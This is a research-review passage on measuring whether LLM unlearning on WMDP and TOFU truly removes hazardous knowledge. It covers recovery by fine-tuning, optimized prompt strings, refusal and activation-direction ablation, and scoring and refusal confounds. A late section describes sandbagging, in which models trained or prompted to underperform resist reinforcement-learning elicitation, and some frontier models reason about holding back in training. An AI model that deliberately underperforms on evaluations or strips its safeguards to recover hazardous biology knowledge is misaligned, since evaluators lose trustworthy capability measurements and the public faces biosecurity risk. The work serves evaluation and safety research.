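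None of the other seven methods showed a comparable rise. Four of them, including gradient difference, had also lowered the models' scores on a short version of MMLU, so general damage may account for part of their resistance. RMU and the remaining two had not lowered those scores.

Jang and colleagues describe RMU's resistance as robust removal, but their evidence does not support a claim that strong. When Doshi and Stickland fine-tuned the same RMU version of Zephyr-7B on general web text, its biology score rose to 65.7%, almost the original model's 66.3%. The model still had the knowledge, even though rewording the questions did not bring it out. This fits the way RMU works, since a question about a virus is still about a virus after it is translated or turned into a poem, and the altered layers can still garble it.

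The RMU model seems to keep some usable knowledge. It gave about 470 valid answers to the original questions, and 38.7% of them were right, about seven standard errors above chance. Perhaps the altered layers react less to some questions than to others.

Forced-choice scoring hides these differences between methods. *Leak@k* (2025) added a fifth option to the biology questions for when the model did not know the answer. The original model chose it 12.4% of the time, the RMU version 62.5% and an NPO version 94.2%. The fifth option was the only one without any biology in it, so the unlearned models may have chosen it because unlearning had made the other four improbable, and not as an admission of ignorance.

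### When letters come back and text does not

The answer format also affects what a successful attack appears to prove. Łucki and colleagues found that placing a single optimized string before every biology question raises an unlearned model's score to 53.9% when it answers by choosing a letter. Feng and colleagues applied the same kind of attack but then had the model write its answers freely, and only 26.3% were right. They concluded that the attack may exaggerate what the model knows, because it improves only the choice of letters.

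A score of 26.3% is about what random guessing would score if the prompt includes the answer options. If the model has to produce the answer from the question alone, guessing would get almost nothing right, and 26.3% would suggest considerable knowledge.

The 53.9% score by letter needs an explanation in either case, since it is more than 20 standard errors above chance. The information that identifies the right option must be in the weights or in the optimized string, and Feng and colleagues suspect that the string supplies some of it. A model that fails to write the answer may still have the information in its weights. The RMU model still wrote gibberish after Hu and colleagues first fine-tuned it, but it gave much better answers once they adapted the attack.

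Feng and colleagues found a similar gap after fine-tuning. The fine-tuned models tended to regain the original model's accuracy in biology when scored by letter, but did not when scored by answer text. The shortfall was clearest for NPO.

Even the ranking of methods can depend on the format. Feng and colleagues took 100 questions from each WMDP subject and searched for the shortest added string that would make a model give the right answer. They counted the attack as a success if the string was short enough. They compared the original Zephyr-7B with its RMU and NPO versions on the subjects each version had unlearned.

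| What counted as the right answer | RMU, compared with the original | NPO, compared with the original |
|---|---|---|
| The right letter is the most probable of the four | Slightly fewer successes | Slightly fewer successes |
| The right letter is more probable than every other token | Far fewer successes | Far fewer successes |
| The model writes the text of the right answer | Fewer successes | More successes |

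A developer who looked only at the second row would conclude that both methods were effective. The third row shows that NPO made the answers easier to extract than they were before it was applied. Feng and colleagues recommend that researchers report how much information a model reveals in each format, not just one.

Free-writing tests also have a weakness, because a model that can no longer write anything sensible fails them too. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, applied twelve unlearning methods to Llama 3 8B and had another model judge whether each written answer implied the correct one. They began each prompt with two examples of how to answer, so that answers wouldn't be marked down for their format alone. The original model got 70% of the questions right, compared with 38% after ELM, 16% after RMU and 2% after NPO.

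RMU and NPO scored almost the same when graded by letter, at 27% and 28%, but their written answers suggest that they failed for different reasons. On one question where both chose the same wrong letter, the RMU model wrote a vague, irrelevant clause and the NPO model repeated a meaningless string. Fan and colleagues examined the scores the models gave each answer letter. They found that NPO had pushed all four letters to similarly low scores, well below those of the tokens in the malformed text. RMU had left the pattern of scores closer to the original but changed how the four options ranked.

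NPO's 2% therefore looks better than it is. The NPO model scored 46% on MMLU, compared with 60% for the RMU model, and it did much worse at following instructions and solving arithmetic problems in writing. An evaluator who relies on free-form answers has to check that the model can still write about other subjects.

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, so a test can check those steps as well as the final answer. *Reasoning Model Unlearning* (2025) applied RMU to such a model and found cases in which the final answer looked unlearned but the reasoning before it still contained sensitive material. A test that checks only the final answer would not detect that material.

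### Small changes to the benchmark

Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Position: LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress* that the results are fragile even when nobody is trying to extract knowledge, unlike in the attacks above. They used only coherent English questions on the benchmark's own topic, without any automated search for prompts that work.

One experiment joined two TOFU questions into one prompt, the first about an invented author the model should have forgotten and the second about one it should remember. It tested two methods that had done well on single questions. A model trained to decline questions about forgotten authors declined to answer either question. The method from *Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts* uses a classifier to spot questions about forgotten material and then corrupts them. It left the whole prompt unchanged,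 and the model named both authors.

Their WMDP experiment changed the MMLU questions, which the model should still answer well, so it does not show a recovery of hazardous knowledge. They replaced one wrong option in each question with the name of a virus that appears often in the unlearning data, and left the correct option in place. The original Zephyr-7B generally did slightly better on the changed questions, presumably because the new option was easy to rule out. The RMU version's score fell by about 28 points, to near chance.

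The experiment shows that RMU causes collateral damage, since a single term in an irrelevant option can disrupt the model's answer. If one such term can spoil an answer about something else, the terms in WMDP questions may lower the score whether or not the model still has the facts.

Thaker and colleagues also found that a method can respond to the layout of the test. The standard software begins each multiple-choice question with a line that names its subject. This line usually included the word "college" in the harmless set but did not in WMDP. The classifier in the first version of the embedding-corruption method had learned to use this difference, and it sorted every question correctly. Without the line, it sorted only 37% correctly, which is worse than chance.

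They then trained their own classifier on half of the WMDP and MMLU questions and used it as a filter on the other half. The filtered system scored 31.7% in biology and 54.1% on MMLU, while RMU scored 31.2% and 57.1%. The filter did not change the model's weights, so the model kept all its knowledge. Someone who saw only the answer letters could not tell its WMDP score from RMU's.

The filter worked because the researchers had trained it on questions in the same format as the test. When they trained it on the WMDP papers and articles instead, it could not distinguish hazardous questions from harmless ones. They recommend that benchmarks include several formats, such as short written answers, and withhold some of them so that developers cannot tailor a method to them.

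### What one format can show

A model that clearly beats chance in one format has relevant knowledge even if it fails in every other format, provided that neither the prompt nor the wording of the options reveals the answers. A chance score when answers are scored by letter shows only that, with that phrasing of the question, the model does not rank the correct letter first more often than chance.

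Asking for only an answer letter can reveal knowledge in a model too damaged to write a sentence, so this format suits a search for remaining knowledge. Written answers are closer to what a user of a hosted model would receive, and low scores on them are more informative when the model still writes well on neighbouring subjects. Low scores across several formats and wordings are good evidence that ordinary questions will not elicit the knowledge. They are much weaker evidence that the knowledge is gone from the weights, since fine-tuning may still recover it.

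## When a restored score proves the knowledge was still there

An unlearned model that scores higher after fine-tuning or with a new prompt may have recovered knowledge still in its weights, been re-taught that knowledge by the test, or merely become better at choosing an answer letter. Feng and colleagues argue that the usual tests often cannot distinguish these cases, because fine-tuning text and prompts both give the model new information. If so, the testing itself may have produced some reported recoveries.

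### Invented people as a control

To test whether fine-tuning can teach held-out answers, Feng and colleagues used Phi-1.5, a small model released before TOFU's invented biographies existed. They wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions, ten for each of TOFU's 200 invented authors, then fine-tuned the model on 100, 200 or 500 of the questions and tested it on others. Its score rose, which should not have happened if the facts were independent. The scores in their chart all lie between roughly 47% and 60%, so the gain was at most about 13 points. The model had not been through unlearning, so the gain could not be recovered knowledge.

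Part of the improvement may come from authors who appear in both the training and held-out questions. A training question about an author's parents or books may well help with a held-out question about the author's country. If the researchers drew the training questions at random, about 92% of the held-out questions would share an author with at least one question in a training set of 500. With a training set of 100, about 37% would.

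The model could also learn patterns that hold across authors. One TOFU author, Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, comes from Kuwait City, and another, Hsiao Yun-Hwa, comes from Taipei. Someone who has never read the biographies can guess these birthplaces from the names, and a little training teaches the model that such guesses are usually right. Guessing of this kind may be why Phi-1.5 got about half the questions right before any training.

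The objection is much weaker when an answer is hard to guess. When Yoon and colleagues restored forgotten TOFU names by fine-tuning on other authors' names, they counted an answer as correct only if it contained the exact full name. A model that had never seen "Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti" would have almost no chance of writing it, so the name must already have been in the weights. The objection still fully applies to four-choice questions, because a small hint can be enough to pick the right option.

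### What a 100-token prompt can hold

Feng and colleagues raise the same objection to optimized prompts, specifically the 100-token string that Łucki and colleagues used to raise RMU's biology score to 53.9%. Feng and colleagues estimate how much information the string could carry and compare it with how much the answers contain.

Picking one of four equally likely options takes log₂ 4 = 2 bits. The WMDP biology set has fewer than 1,300 questions, the model got nearly 55% of them right, and its vocabulary has about 32,000 tokens. The two sides of the estimate are therefore

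answers: 1,300 × 2 × 0.55 = 1,430 bits

string: 100 × log₂ 32,000 ≈ 1,500 bits

The string has just enough room for the answers, so Feng and colleagues conclude that it may have taught them to the model.

The figure of 1,430 bits is too high, because a model gets a quarter of the questions right by guessing. A string that listed the answers to 491 of the 1,273 questions and left the model to guess the rest would also produce a score of 53.9%. An efficient code could manage with even less, since it can make every answer a little more likely to be right instead of storing some answers perfectly. Information theory gives the minimum for an accuracy of a as

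bits per question = 2 − H(a) − (1 − a) · log₂ 3

where H(a) = −a · log₂ a − (1 − a) · log₂(1 − a). For a = 0.539 this is 0.27 bits per question.

| Way of counting | Bits needed |
|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues' estimate | 1,430 |
| Listing 491 answers and guessing the rest | 982 |
| The most efficient code possible | about 350 |

With the correction, the string can hold about four times the necessary information, so the objection is stronger in terms of capacity than the original estimate suggests.

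But every string of 100 tokens has the same capacity, whatever it contains. A string can contain the answers only if the process that wrote it had access to them. Łucki and colleagues optimized their string on only six questions, whose answers amount to 12 bits, and used none of the other 1,267.

The answers could have reached the string in one other way, through the original model, which knows many of them. The attack also favours strings that make the unlearned model's activations resemble the original model's. However, the search compares the two models only on the six questions, and activations on a question about one pathogen should reveal very little about the answer to a question about another. The unlearned model would also have to decode hundreds of answers from a nonsensical string without having learned the code. It is much more likely that the string stops the model from recognizing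 the text as hazardous, as Łucki and colleagues designed it to do.

Feng and colleagues support their estimate with an experiment on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. They fine-tuned a copy of the model on the WMDP biology test until it overfitted, then used seven of the questions to optimize a string on this copy. Placing the string before the questions raised the original model's score from 39.9% to 53.8%, or about 177 more correct answers. They take this as evidence that an optimized prompt can inject knowledge.

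The answers to seven questions amount to 14 bits, so little information about the other answers could have entered the string. The ordinary model may have known more than its 39.9% showed, and the string may have helped it handle the format. Optimizing a second string on the ordinary model, with the same seven questions, would help settle this. If that string worked equally well, the overtrained copy's memorized answers would have contributed nothing.

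Still, a string in the experiment added 14 points to the score of a model that had not undergone unlearning, so a rise of that size need not mean that unlearning had hidden anything. Łucki and colleagues report no score for the original Zephyr-7B with their optimized string, so we can't rule out that some of the string's 24-point effect on the RMU model would have appeared in the original model too.

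Feng and colleagues recommend that researchers disclose an "injection budget", a limit on how much information a test may put into the model. That would be useful if the budget measured information about the answers. A budget based on the length of the prompt or training text would rule out harmless tests along with suspect ones. Every WMDP answer could fit in a few pages, so a limit low enough to exclude them would also exclude a few pages of unrelated text.

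### Selecting and teaching

A model can improve a great deal from very little information if it already has the relevant ability. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with the question "What is 2 + 2?" The desired reply could be "4", "a simple addition problem" or "2 × 2". If the model can already add, it needs only one example showing which kind of reply is wanted.

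Their measure, excess description length, estimates how much a model absorbs from its training examples that also helps with new ones:

excess description length = sum over examples of (loss just before training on the example − final loss on new examples)

Suppose two models each train on 100 four-choice questions. Both start with a loss of 2 bits per question, as expected from guessing, and end at 0.5 bits on new questions. The first model's loss drops to its final level after two examples, so it has absorbed 2 × 1.5 = 3 bits. The second model's loss stays at 2 bits for 80 examples and then drops, so it has absorbed 80 × 1.5 = 120 bits. The first model needed far less information to reach the same score, which suggests that the training only brought out something it could already do.

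Donoway and colleagues also show that their measure has an expected value of zero when a model is trained on random labels, because such labels don't help with new examples. This suggests a simple check on fine-tuning tests that use questions, which is to scramble the answers in the training set. If the held-out score rises just as much, the correct answers cannot be the cause. The researchers also warn that models learn an answer format quickly, which produces an early improvement that is easy to mistake for ability. Their argument relies on simplified mathematical models, and the measure depends on the training procedure, so it gives no fixed number of bits that separates recovery from re-teaching.

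The same calculation applies to the ten general biology passages that raised RMU's score to 61.6%. By the formula for the most efficient code, teaching the model enough to raise its score that far would take at least 540 bits of information about the WMDP answers. Ten long passages contain far more than 540 bits in total, but passages chosen to exclude hazardous topics should contain very few bits about those answers. Getting the model to stop garbling biology would take much less information.

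Another of Feng and colleagues' experiments fits this explanation, although they present it as evidence of injected information. They took two unlearned models, one trained to forget multiple-choice questions and the other to forget scientific papers, and fine-tuned each on harmless biology in both formats. Scores tended to recover with fewer examples when the format matched the one used for unlearning, even when the two formats carried the same information. If the models were learning the answers from the content, the format should matter less. However, the comparison is confounded because they used NPO to unlearn the questions and RMU to unlearn the papers.

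### Training on school mathematics

A more direct way to rule out re-teaching is to fine-tune on text unrelated to biology. In August 2026 a researcher did this with six unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The problems contain no virology, and their answers are numbers, so they give the models no practice in choosing between A, B, C and D.

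The original model scored 73.2% on the biology questions. In the table, ILU marks variants of RMU and NPO, and IDK-AP is a method that trains a model to reply that it doesn't know.

| Method | Biology before → after | Share of gap recovered | MMLU before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.1% → 69.5% | 92% | 62.5% → 59.2% |
| RMU with ILU | 34.0% → 57.8% | 61% | 65.3% → 59.4% |
| NPO | 26.8% → 49.3% | 48% | 54.6% → 52.8% |
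| NPO with ILU | 27.2% → 44.3% | 37% | 54.7% → 57.1% |
| IDK-AP | 35.2% → 40.4% | 14% | 47.3% → 41.1% |
| Gradient difference | 26.4% → 54.1% | 59% | 24.9% → 54.7% |

The RMU result is very hard to explain as re-teaching. Arithmetic problems cannot have supplied the answers to more than 500 additional biology questions, and the model's general knowledge fell slightly, so it had not become more capable overall.

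Gradient difference is more ambiguous. Its biology score rose by 27.7 points, but its MMLU score rose by 29.8. Unlearning had damaged the whole model, and further training repaired much of the damage. The score of 54.1% could reflect recovered hazardous facts, enough recovered general biology and reading ability to eliminate implausible options, or both.

The repair is notable because Ataee and Triantafillou saw almost no recovery when they fine-tuned a similarly damaged gradient-difference model on text from the forget set. A model that does not recover with one kind of training may therefore still recover with another.

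### Changing the model without training it

The same researcher tested whether the six models were merely refusing. Earlier work had found that refusal in language models depends largely on a single direction in activation space, and that removing it stops the model from refusing. The researcher looked for such a direction in each unlearned model and found a clean one only in the ILU variant of RMU. Removing it cut refusals of harmful requests from 98% to 0%, but the biology score did not recover, and the 95% confidence interval ruled out a gain of more than 1.4 points.

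In that model, unlearning and refusal evidently work through separate mechanisms, so a jailbreak that only disables refusal probably wouldn't bring the knowledge back. The null result applies only to that model. Among the other five, removing the direction only partly reduced refusals in the RMU model. The IDK-AP model already complied with most harmful requests, although the original Llama had refused 98% of them. The remaining three produced text too damaged for a meaningful test.

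A different direction did restore the scores. The researcher averaged the difference between the original and unlearned models' activations on hazardous text, then removed that direction from the unlearned model. This raised the biology score from 28.0% to 53.9% for RMU, from 34.3% to 57.9% for its ILU variant, and from 26.6% to 56.4% for NPO. MMLU scores stayed flat, and removing random directions had no significant effect. The procedure gives the model no text to learn from and removes the same direction for every question, so it is unlikely to have supplied the individual answers.

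Łucki and colleagues had found something similar in Zephyr-7B. Removing a separate direction at each layer raised the RMU model's biology score to 64.7%, slightly above the original model's 64.4%. In another experiment, deleting 0.9% of the RMU model's weights raised the score to 54.0%. They used hazardous text to choose the directions and the weights, so both procedures used some outside information. Even so, deleting weights seems unlikely to teach a model virology.

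### Right letters with wrong reasons

The August researcher removed the averaged direction, then read the full text that the two RMU models wrote for questions they got right only after the removal. The table also covers questions each model answered correctly both before and after.

| Model and questions | Sound reasoning | Text doesn't support the answer | Contradictory or incoherent |
|---|---|---|---|
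| RMU, newly correct | 40% | 23% | 37% |
| RMU, correct throughout | 63% | 0% | 37% |
| RMU with ILU, newly correct | 47% | 10% | 43% |
| RMU with ILU, correct throughout | 60% | 10% | 30% |

Many of the incoherent explanations seem to come from damage caused by unlearning, since they were also common for answers that had been right all along. In the original Llama, only about 6.7% of explanations were contradictory.

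The samples were small. All the percentages are consistent with groups of 30 answers, which would give the 40% a margin of error of about 18 points. With groups that small, the difference between newly correct answers and those correct throughout could be due to chance. The researcher also read a smaller set of answers from after the mathematics training and saw a similar pattern, but knew which model had written each one.

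If 40% is roughly right for the RMU model, the model gave sound reasoning for at least 10 of the 26 points it gained, or about 130 questions. That is well short of the full gain, but far more than one would expect from a model with no knowledge of the subject.

### Four conditions

These results suggest four conditions for treating a restored score as recovered knowledge:

1. The added text or prompt says nothing about the answers.
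2. A model that never had the knowledge gains nothing from the same treatment.
3. The model's general ability stays about the same.
4. The model's written answers make sense.

Hu and colleagues call it a key assumption that their fine-tuning text gives no direct information about the test questions. The TOFU experiment shows that indirect information can matter too, and a control model that never learned the material is the best way to detect it. If the control's score rises as well, the evaluator can subtract its gain:

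recovery = (rise in the unlearned model) − (rise in the control)

If the unlearned model rises by 30 points and the control by 6, about 24 points need another explanation. *UNO* (2025) makes a similar comparison for image generators. It takes an unlearned model and a model that never saw the forgotten images, trains both on 20 of those images, and compares how often each then produces such images.

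In *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, Yang and Yeung (2026) built matched controls by teaching invented facts to nine small language models. Each control went through the same training as the model to be unlearned, but without the facts to be forgotten. Because training is partly random, the researchers built the controls several times. For nine facts in ten, the score on new wordings shifted by no more than 0.93 nats between builds. (A nat is a unit of log-probability, and a difference of one nat is a factor of 2.7 in probability.) In the least stable family of models, the figure was 2.92 nats. A small difference between an unlearned model and a single control may therefore come only from randomness in training.

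A control also needs enough facts. Yang and Yeung tested whether unlearned models found the forgotten facts more probable than facts they had never seen, relative to the model before it learned anything. With four facts of each kind, the two kinds can be ordered in only 70 ways, so chance alone would rank all four forgotten facts above all four unseen ones one time in 70. After correcting for the number of models compared, the test could not have found evidence of remaining knowledge in any of the 820 unlearned models, however much they still knew. With 16 never-learned facts, it found such evidence in 498.

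Such a control is hard to build for WMDP because it would require training another large model without the hazardous documents. Fine-tuning on unrelated text is a good substitute, since mathematics problems are unlikely to teach a model virology.

Clean data and a control help show whether the knowledge was still in the weights, while steady general ability and sensible writing help show whether the model could use it. The ILU variant of NPO rose to 44.3%, about 16 standard errors above chance, and arithmetic problems could not have taught it the correct letters. Its weights must have held something that helps to identify the right options, even if only general biology, though the August researcher dismissed the rise as a shift in letter choices. The variant also wrote incoherent text, which shows that it could not turn what it held into a useful answer in that state.

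The data in Deeb and Roger's held-out-facts test are fairly clean, because they chose facts that don't reveal one another. They also state the control condition, that training on the accessible facts should not help a model that never learned either set. But they checked it only on invented birthdays, so some leakage between questions remains possible for the historical dates and WMDP facts. The leak in the TOFU questions was at most about 13 points, even though the same authors probably appeared in both the training and held-out questions. A leak of that size would explain only part of a return to 88% of the original accuracy. General ability is not a serious concern either, since they had capped the damage to it. The test is strong evidence that the information was still in the weights, but because it used only multiple-choice questions, it is weak evidence about whether the models could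 explain that information.

The ten-example result from Łucki and colleagues also holds up. Feng and colleagues cite it as 62.4% after training on five retain-set examples, but that score came from forget-set examples. The ten passages of general biology changed the MMLU score by less than two points. The main results include no control model that had never learned the material. The mathematics experiment partly makes up for this, because training without any biology closed the same share of the score gap for RMU, 92%, in a different model. The evidence is again weaker for written answers, since Hu's team found that ordinary fine-tuning after RMU restored multiple-choice answers but very little of the ability to write them out.

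The optimized string meets fewer of the conditions. It was fitted using the original model as a guide, it has no control, and Łucki and colleagues report that the answers it produced in conversation were often wrong and overconfident. When Feng and colleagues tested written answers, the string raised RMU's accuracy from 10.6% to 26.3%, about a third of the way to the original model's 59.7%. It closed 70% of the gap when the model only had to choose a letter.

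## Refusal training, deliberate underperformance and how developers report scores

Refusal training can also lower a model's WMDP score without any unlearning. The model may refuse a question about enhancing a pathogen because it resembles a hazardous request, even though it is multiple choice. The developer isn't trying to remove knowledge, but the score may still fall a long way, depending largely on how the evaluator handles refusals.

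### One model, four scores

Suppose a model would get 70% of the questions right if it answered them all, but it declines 80% of them. Out of 1,000 questions, it answers 200. If it is as accurate on these as it would be on the rest, it gets 140 right.

| Treatment of the 800 refusals | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as wrong | 140 / 1,000 | 14% |
| Given the 25% credit of a guess | (140 + 200) / 1,000 | 34% |
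| Left out | 140 / 200 | 70% |
| Forced-choice scoring, if training changed only the model's text | 700 / 1,000 | 70% |

A reader who saw only the 34% might take it for the result of fairly thorough unlearning.

A model that would refuse a question can still get it right under forced-choice scoring, which depends only on which of the four answer letters has the highest probability. Before refusal training, the model might give the right letter a probability of 0.6 and each wrong one 0.1. Afterwards, nearly all the probability may go to the opening words of a refusal, with 0.006 left for the right letter and 0.001 for each wrong one. The right letter is still the most probable of the four, so the score doesn't change.

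Leaving refusals out gives the correct 70% only because of the assumption that the model is equally accurate on both groups of questions. If r is the share it declines, a its accuracy on the questions it answers and b the accuracy it would have had on the others, then

score without refusals = (1 − r)·a + r·b

With r = 0.8 and a = 0.7, this could be anything from 14% (b = 0) to 94% (b = 1). We can infer little about b from the answered questions, because a model presumably declines the questions that look most hazardous, and it may know more or less about those than about the ones it answers.

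xAI, the developer of the Grok models, left refusals out when scoring an internal test of AI engineering described in its *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026). One rival model, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 2 of the 29 tasks and scored 52.1% on the others. Counting the two refusals as failures would lower its score to 48.5%. Readers can calculate this because xAI published the number of refusals. The developers of CWM likewise published gpt-oss-120b's refusal rates on WMDP, which were too low to change its scores much.

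### When refusal training also changes the letters

Refusal training sometimes changes how a model ranks the answer letters, so the last row of the table doesn't always hold. Łucki and colleagues trained a version of Zephyr-7B to refuse questions on the WMDP topics, to compare with the unlearned versions. Under forced-choice scoring, its biology score fell from 64.4% to 27.9%, slightly lower than after RMU or NPO. The margin of error on each score is about 2.5 points, so the three models are practically indistinguishable by this measure.

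The researchers used direct preference optimization (DPO), a common form of preference training. GPT-4 wrote questions based on the hazardous papers. For each question, the preferred reply was one of 80 stock refusals and the rejected reply was the correct option. The researchers reversed the preference for general biology questions so that the model would keep answering them.

Write p for the probability of the correct option and q for that of the refusal, with p₀ and q₀ for the same probabilities under the original model. The DPO loss is

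L = average of log(1 + ((p/p₀) / (q/q₀))^β)

Training can lower this loss by making the refusal more probable or the correct answer less probable. A tenfold rise in q has the same effect on it as a tenfold fall in p. If q stayed at its original value, the loss would be the NPO loss apart from a constant factor. This kind of refusal training therefore includes a form of unlearning, which probably explains why the forced-choice score fell so far. Training the model only to imitate refusals doesn't directly penalize the correct answer, so the score might fall much less.

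The refusal-trained model's score also came back in the tests that had undone unlearning:

| Version of Zephyr-7B | Biology | Best biology score read from any layer | Biology after training on ten general biology passages | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.4% | 66.2% | not tested | 58.1% |
| RMU | 29.9% | 31.8% | 61.6% | 57.1% |
| NPO | 29.5% | 38.6% | 52.7% | 52.1% |
| Refusal training | 27.9% | 48.2% | 57.0% | 49.7% |

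The ten passages closed 80% of the gap for the refusal-trained model, compared with 92% for RMU and 66% for NPO. Three other recovery tests raised the refusal-trained model's score to about 50%. By these tests, RMU was no harder to undo than refusal training, and NPO was only somewhat harder. Łucki and colleagues therefore questioned whether unlearning has much advantage over ordinary safety training.

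The third column does separate the methods. Its figures come from a technique that converts each layer's activations directly into probabilities for the four answer letters, as if that layer were the last. In the refusal-trained model, the best layer favored the right letter 48.2% of the time, compared with 27.9% for the final output. (The paper's main text gives a higher figure for the best layer, 56%.) Apparently, the model's earlier layers still compute many of the right answers, and later layers override them. After RMU, which garbles the activations for hazardous text in early layers, hardly any layer does better than chance.

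### Low scores without refusals

When a model is trained both to forget and to refuse, the two effects can work through separate mechanisms. *Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models* reported in August 2026 that removing the refusal behaviour from one unlearned version of Llama 3 did not change its biology score. *Beyond Forgetting* found that a developer can choose whether forgetting comes with refusal. One variant of its unlearning method made models refuse harmless instructions, while another stopped them from refusing harmful ones. The original models had refused 90% and 98% of the harmful instructions. These rates are approximate because the study counted refusals by searching for stock phrases such as "As an AI language model".

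A low WMDP score is therefore not evidence that a model will refuse dangerous requests. The model could help with any harmful task it still has the knowledge for.

Researchers can check whether a test of unlearning is detecting refusal by running it on a model that refuses but has not unlearned anything. *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning* (2026) does this with two controls on Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that processes both images and text. The first adds an instruction to each of 120 questions telling the model to reply only "I don't know". The second shifts the model's activations in a direction associated with refusal, which the researchers computed from 32 questions. Both leave the weights unchanged, so neither removes any knowledge. If the controls get the same result on a test as an unlearned model, a good result on that test is not evidence of removal.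 Researchers could use the same controls with WMDP.

### Wrong answers on purpose

A refusal is visible in the text, but a model could also hide what it knows by deliberately choosing wrong answers, which researchers call sandbagging. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) defines sandbagging as strategic underperformance during evaluation and distinguishes it from ordinary failure and from refusal for safety reasons. A model might sandbag because someone told or trained it to, or of its own accord.

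Forced-choice scoring doesn't prevent deliberate underperformance, because the model may assign the highest probability to a wrong letter. The score reveals the underperformance only if it falls well below chance, which is 25% on four-option questions. Suppose a model knows 60% of the answers and guesses the rest, so that it would normally score 70%. If it deliberately answers all the questions it knows incorrectly, it scores 10%. If it answers a quarter of them correctly, it scores 15% + 10% = 25%, the same as a model that knows nothing.

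Niyigaba and colleagues tested how models perform when prompted to underperform. They gave 400 MMLU questions to four open-weight models with roughly 20 to 70 billion parameters. One prompt told the model to answer correctly, and another gave it an incentive to answer incorrectly. The weights were identical in both conditions, so missing knowledge cannot explain the lower score under the second prompt.

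To look for signs of sandbagging inside the models, the researchers measured how closely the activity of different attention heads (components that carry information from one token to another) varied together, and sorted the heads into groups. Connections within the groups were weaker during sandbagging in all four models, with each of the four grouping methods they tried. Switching off the heads that had lost the most connections restored some of the hidden accuracy and never lowered accuracy in the honest condition by more than 1.25 points. This check is promising, but it requires an honest condition for comparison, which an evaluator may not have if they suspect that a model that was not told to sandbag is doing so.

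The clearest evidence for WMDP comes from *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026), in which researchers trained models to do badly on WMDP and a test of laboratory virology while keeping their abilities on unrelated tasks. They then tried to restore the lost ability with reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training reinforces the ones that earn a reward. Before releasing a model, developers use this method to estimate the most it can do. The models resisted the training, and their scores stayed near the lowered level.

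Reinforcement learning can fail in this way because it learns only from the answers the model tries. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a question, scoring 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If two attempts are right, the average is 0.25, and training makes those two more likely because they score 0.75 above it. If all eight are wrong, every attempt equals the average and there is nothing to reinforce. An evaluator would see the score stay flat during training, as it would for a model that lacked the knowledge.

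Ordinary fine-tuning on harmless worked examples quickly restored the hidden abilities, so a low score that survives reinforcement learning alone is weaker evidence of inability than it appears. Jang, Falck and colleagues could also detect the underperformance by monitoring the models' reasoning or actions and by adding random noise to their weights, but they concluded only that simple forms of it are detectable. Earlier researchers trained models to imitate a weaker model unless the prompt contained a password, and reinforcement learning did mostly recover those models' hidden abilities. How well this kind of test works evidently depends on how the model learned to underperform.

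The evidence that models would deliberately underperform unprompted is weaker. Niyigaba and colleagues cite controlled experiments in which models underperformed without an explicit instruction. Jang, Falck and colleagues found that current frontier models sometimes reason about holding back during training if they have enough information about their situation. They did so more often when they picked up this information from their surroundings than when a system prompt supplied it. The models could devise such strategies but were less likely to carry them out. These findings do not show that a model has lowered its own WMDP score without being trained or told to, but they mean evaluators can no longer dismiss the possibility.

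### Five Grok model cards

A model card is a developer's description of a model and the tests it has been through. xAI published WMDP scores in five model cards between August 2025 and August 2026: the *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), the *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), the *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), the *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) and the card for Grok 4.6 (2026).

| Model | Card | Biology | Chemistry | Cybersecurity | Safeguards during the test |
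|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | August 2025 | 87% | 83% | 79% | Removed |
| Grok 4.1 | November 2025 | 87% | 84% | 84% | Removed |
| Grok 4.20 | April 2026 | 91% | 90% | 91% | "Pre-mitigation" |
| Grok 4.5 | July 2026 | 90.9% | 87.3% | 83.2% | None |
| Grok 4.6 | August 2026 | 90.0% | 85.3% | 90.1% | No production safeguards |

The Grok 4 figures are for the version offered through the API, and the Grok 4.1 figures are for the configuration that reasons before it answers. Grok 4.5's cybersecurity score is missing from its own model card and comes from the next model card.

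All these scores are high, so the cards don't show how xAI would treat a low one. xAI ran all five tests without at least some of its safeguards and measured refusals separately. A single score obtained with the safeguards on would have combined the model's ability with its willingness to answer. On the Grok 4.6 card, the model scores 90% on WMDP biology but refuses every dangerous request in xAI's own biology and chemistry sets. Without safeguards, it also reproduced 79.7% of the software vulnerabilities in a cybersecurity test called CyberGym, but with them it complied with 6.9% of the harmful or dual-use requests in a different test.

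### What "without safeguards" covers

The cards are less clear about which safeguards xAI removed. A filter that blocks dangerous requests runs outside the model and is easy to switch off, while refusal training changes the model's weights. xAI lists both among its safeguards for Grok 4.6 and states that its results come from the final deployed version unless it says otherwise. The tested model had probably been through refusal training and had only its filters and instructions removed, but xAI doesn't say so explicitly.

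Earlier cards have similar gaps. xAI tested Grok 4.1 with its production system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation, but removed safeguards for the dangerous-capability tests. The Grok 4 card had listed the system prompt as a safeguard. For Grok 4.20, xAI defines "pre-mitigation" as before it implemented any safeguards, which could mean an earlier version of the model or the final one with its filters off.

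xAI doesn't state in any of the five cards whether it scored WMDP by taking the most probable letter or by having the model write an answer, or how it counted any refusals. These details might help explain why the cybersecurity score fell from 91% for Grok 4.20 to 83.2% for Grok 4.5, then rose to 90.1% for Grok 4.6. With 1,987 questions, chance variation can't explain an eight-point drop. Grok 4.5 began a new family of models, so it may have known less. But a model that would otherwise get 91% right would also score 83.2% if it refused about 9% of the questions and those refusals counted as wrong (0.91 × 0.914 = 0.832). Nothing in the cards suggests that this happened, but a published refusal rate would show whether it did.

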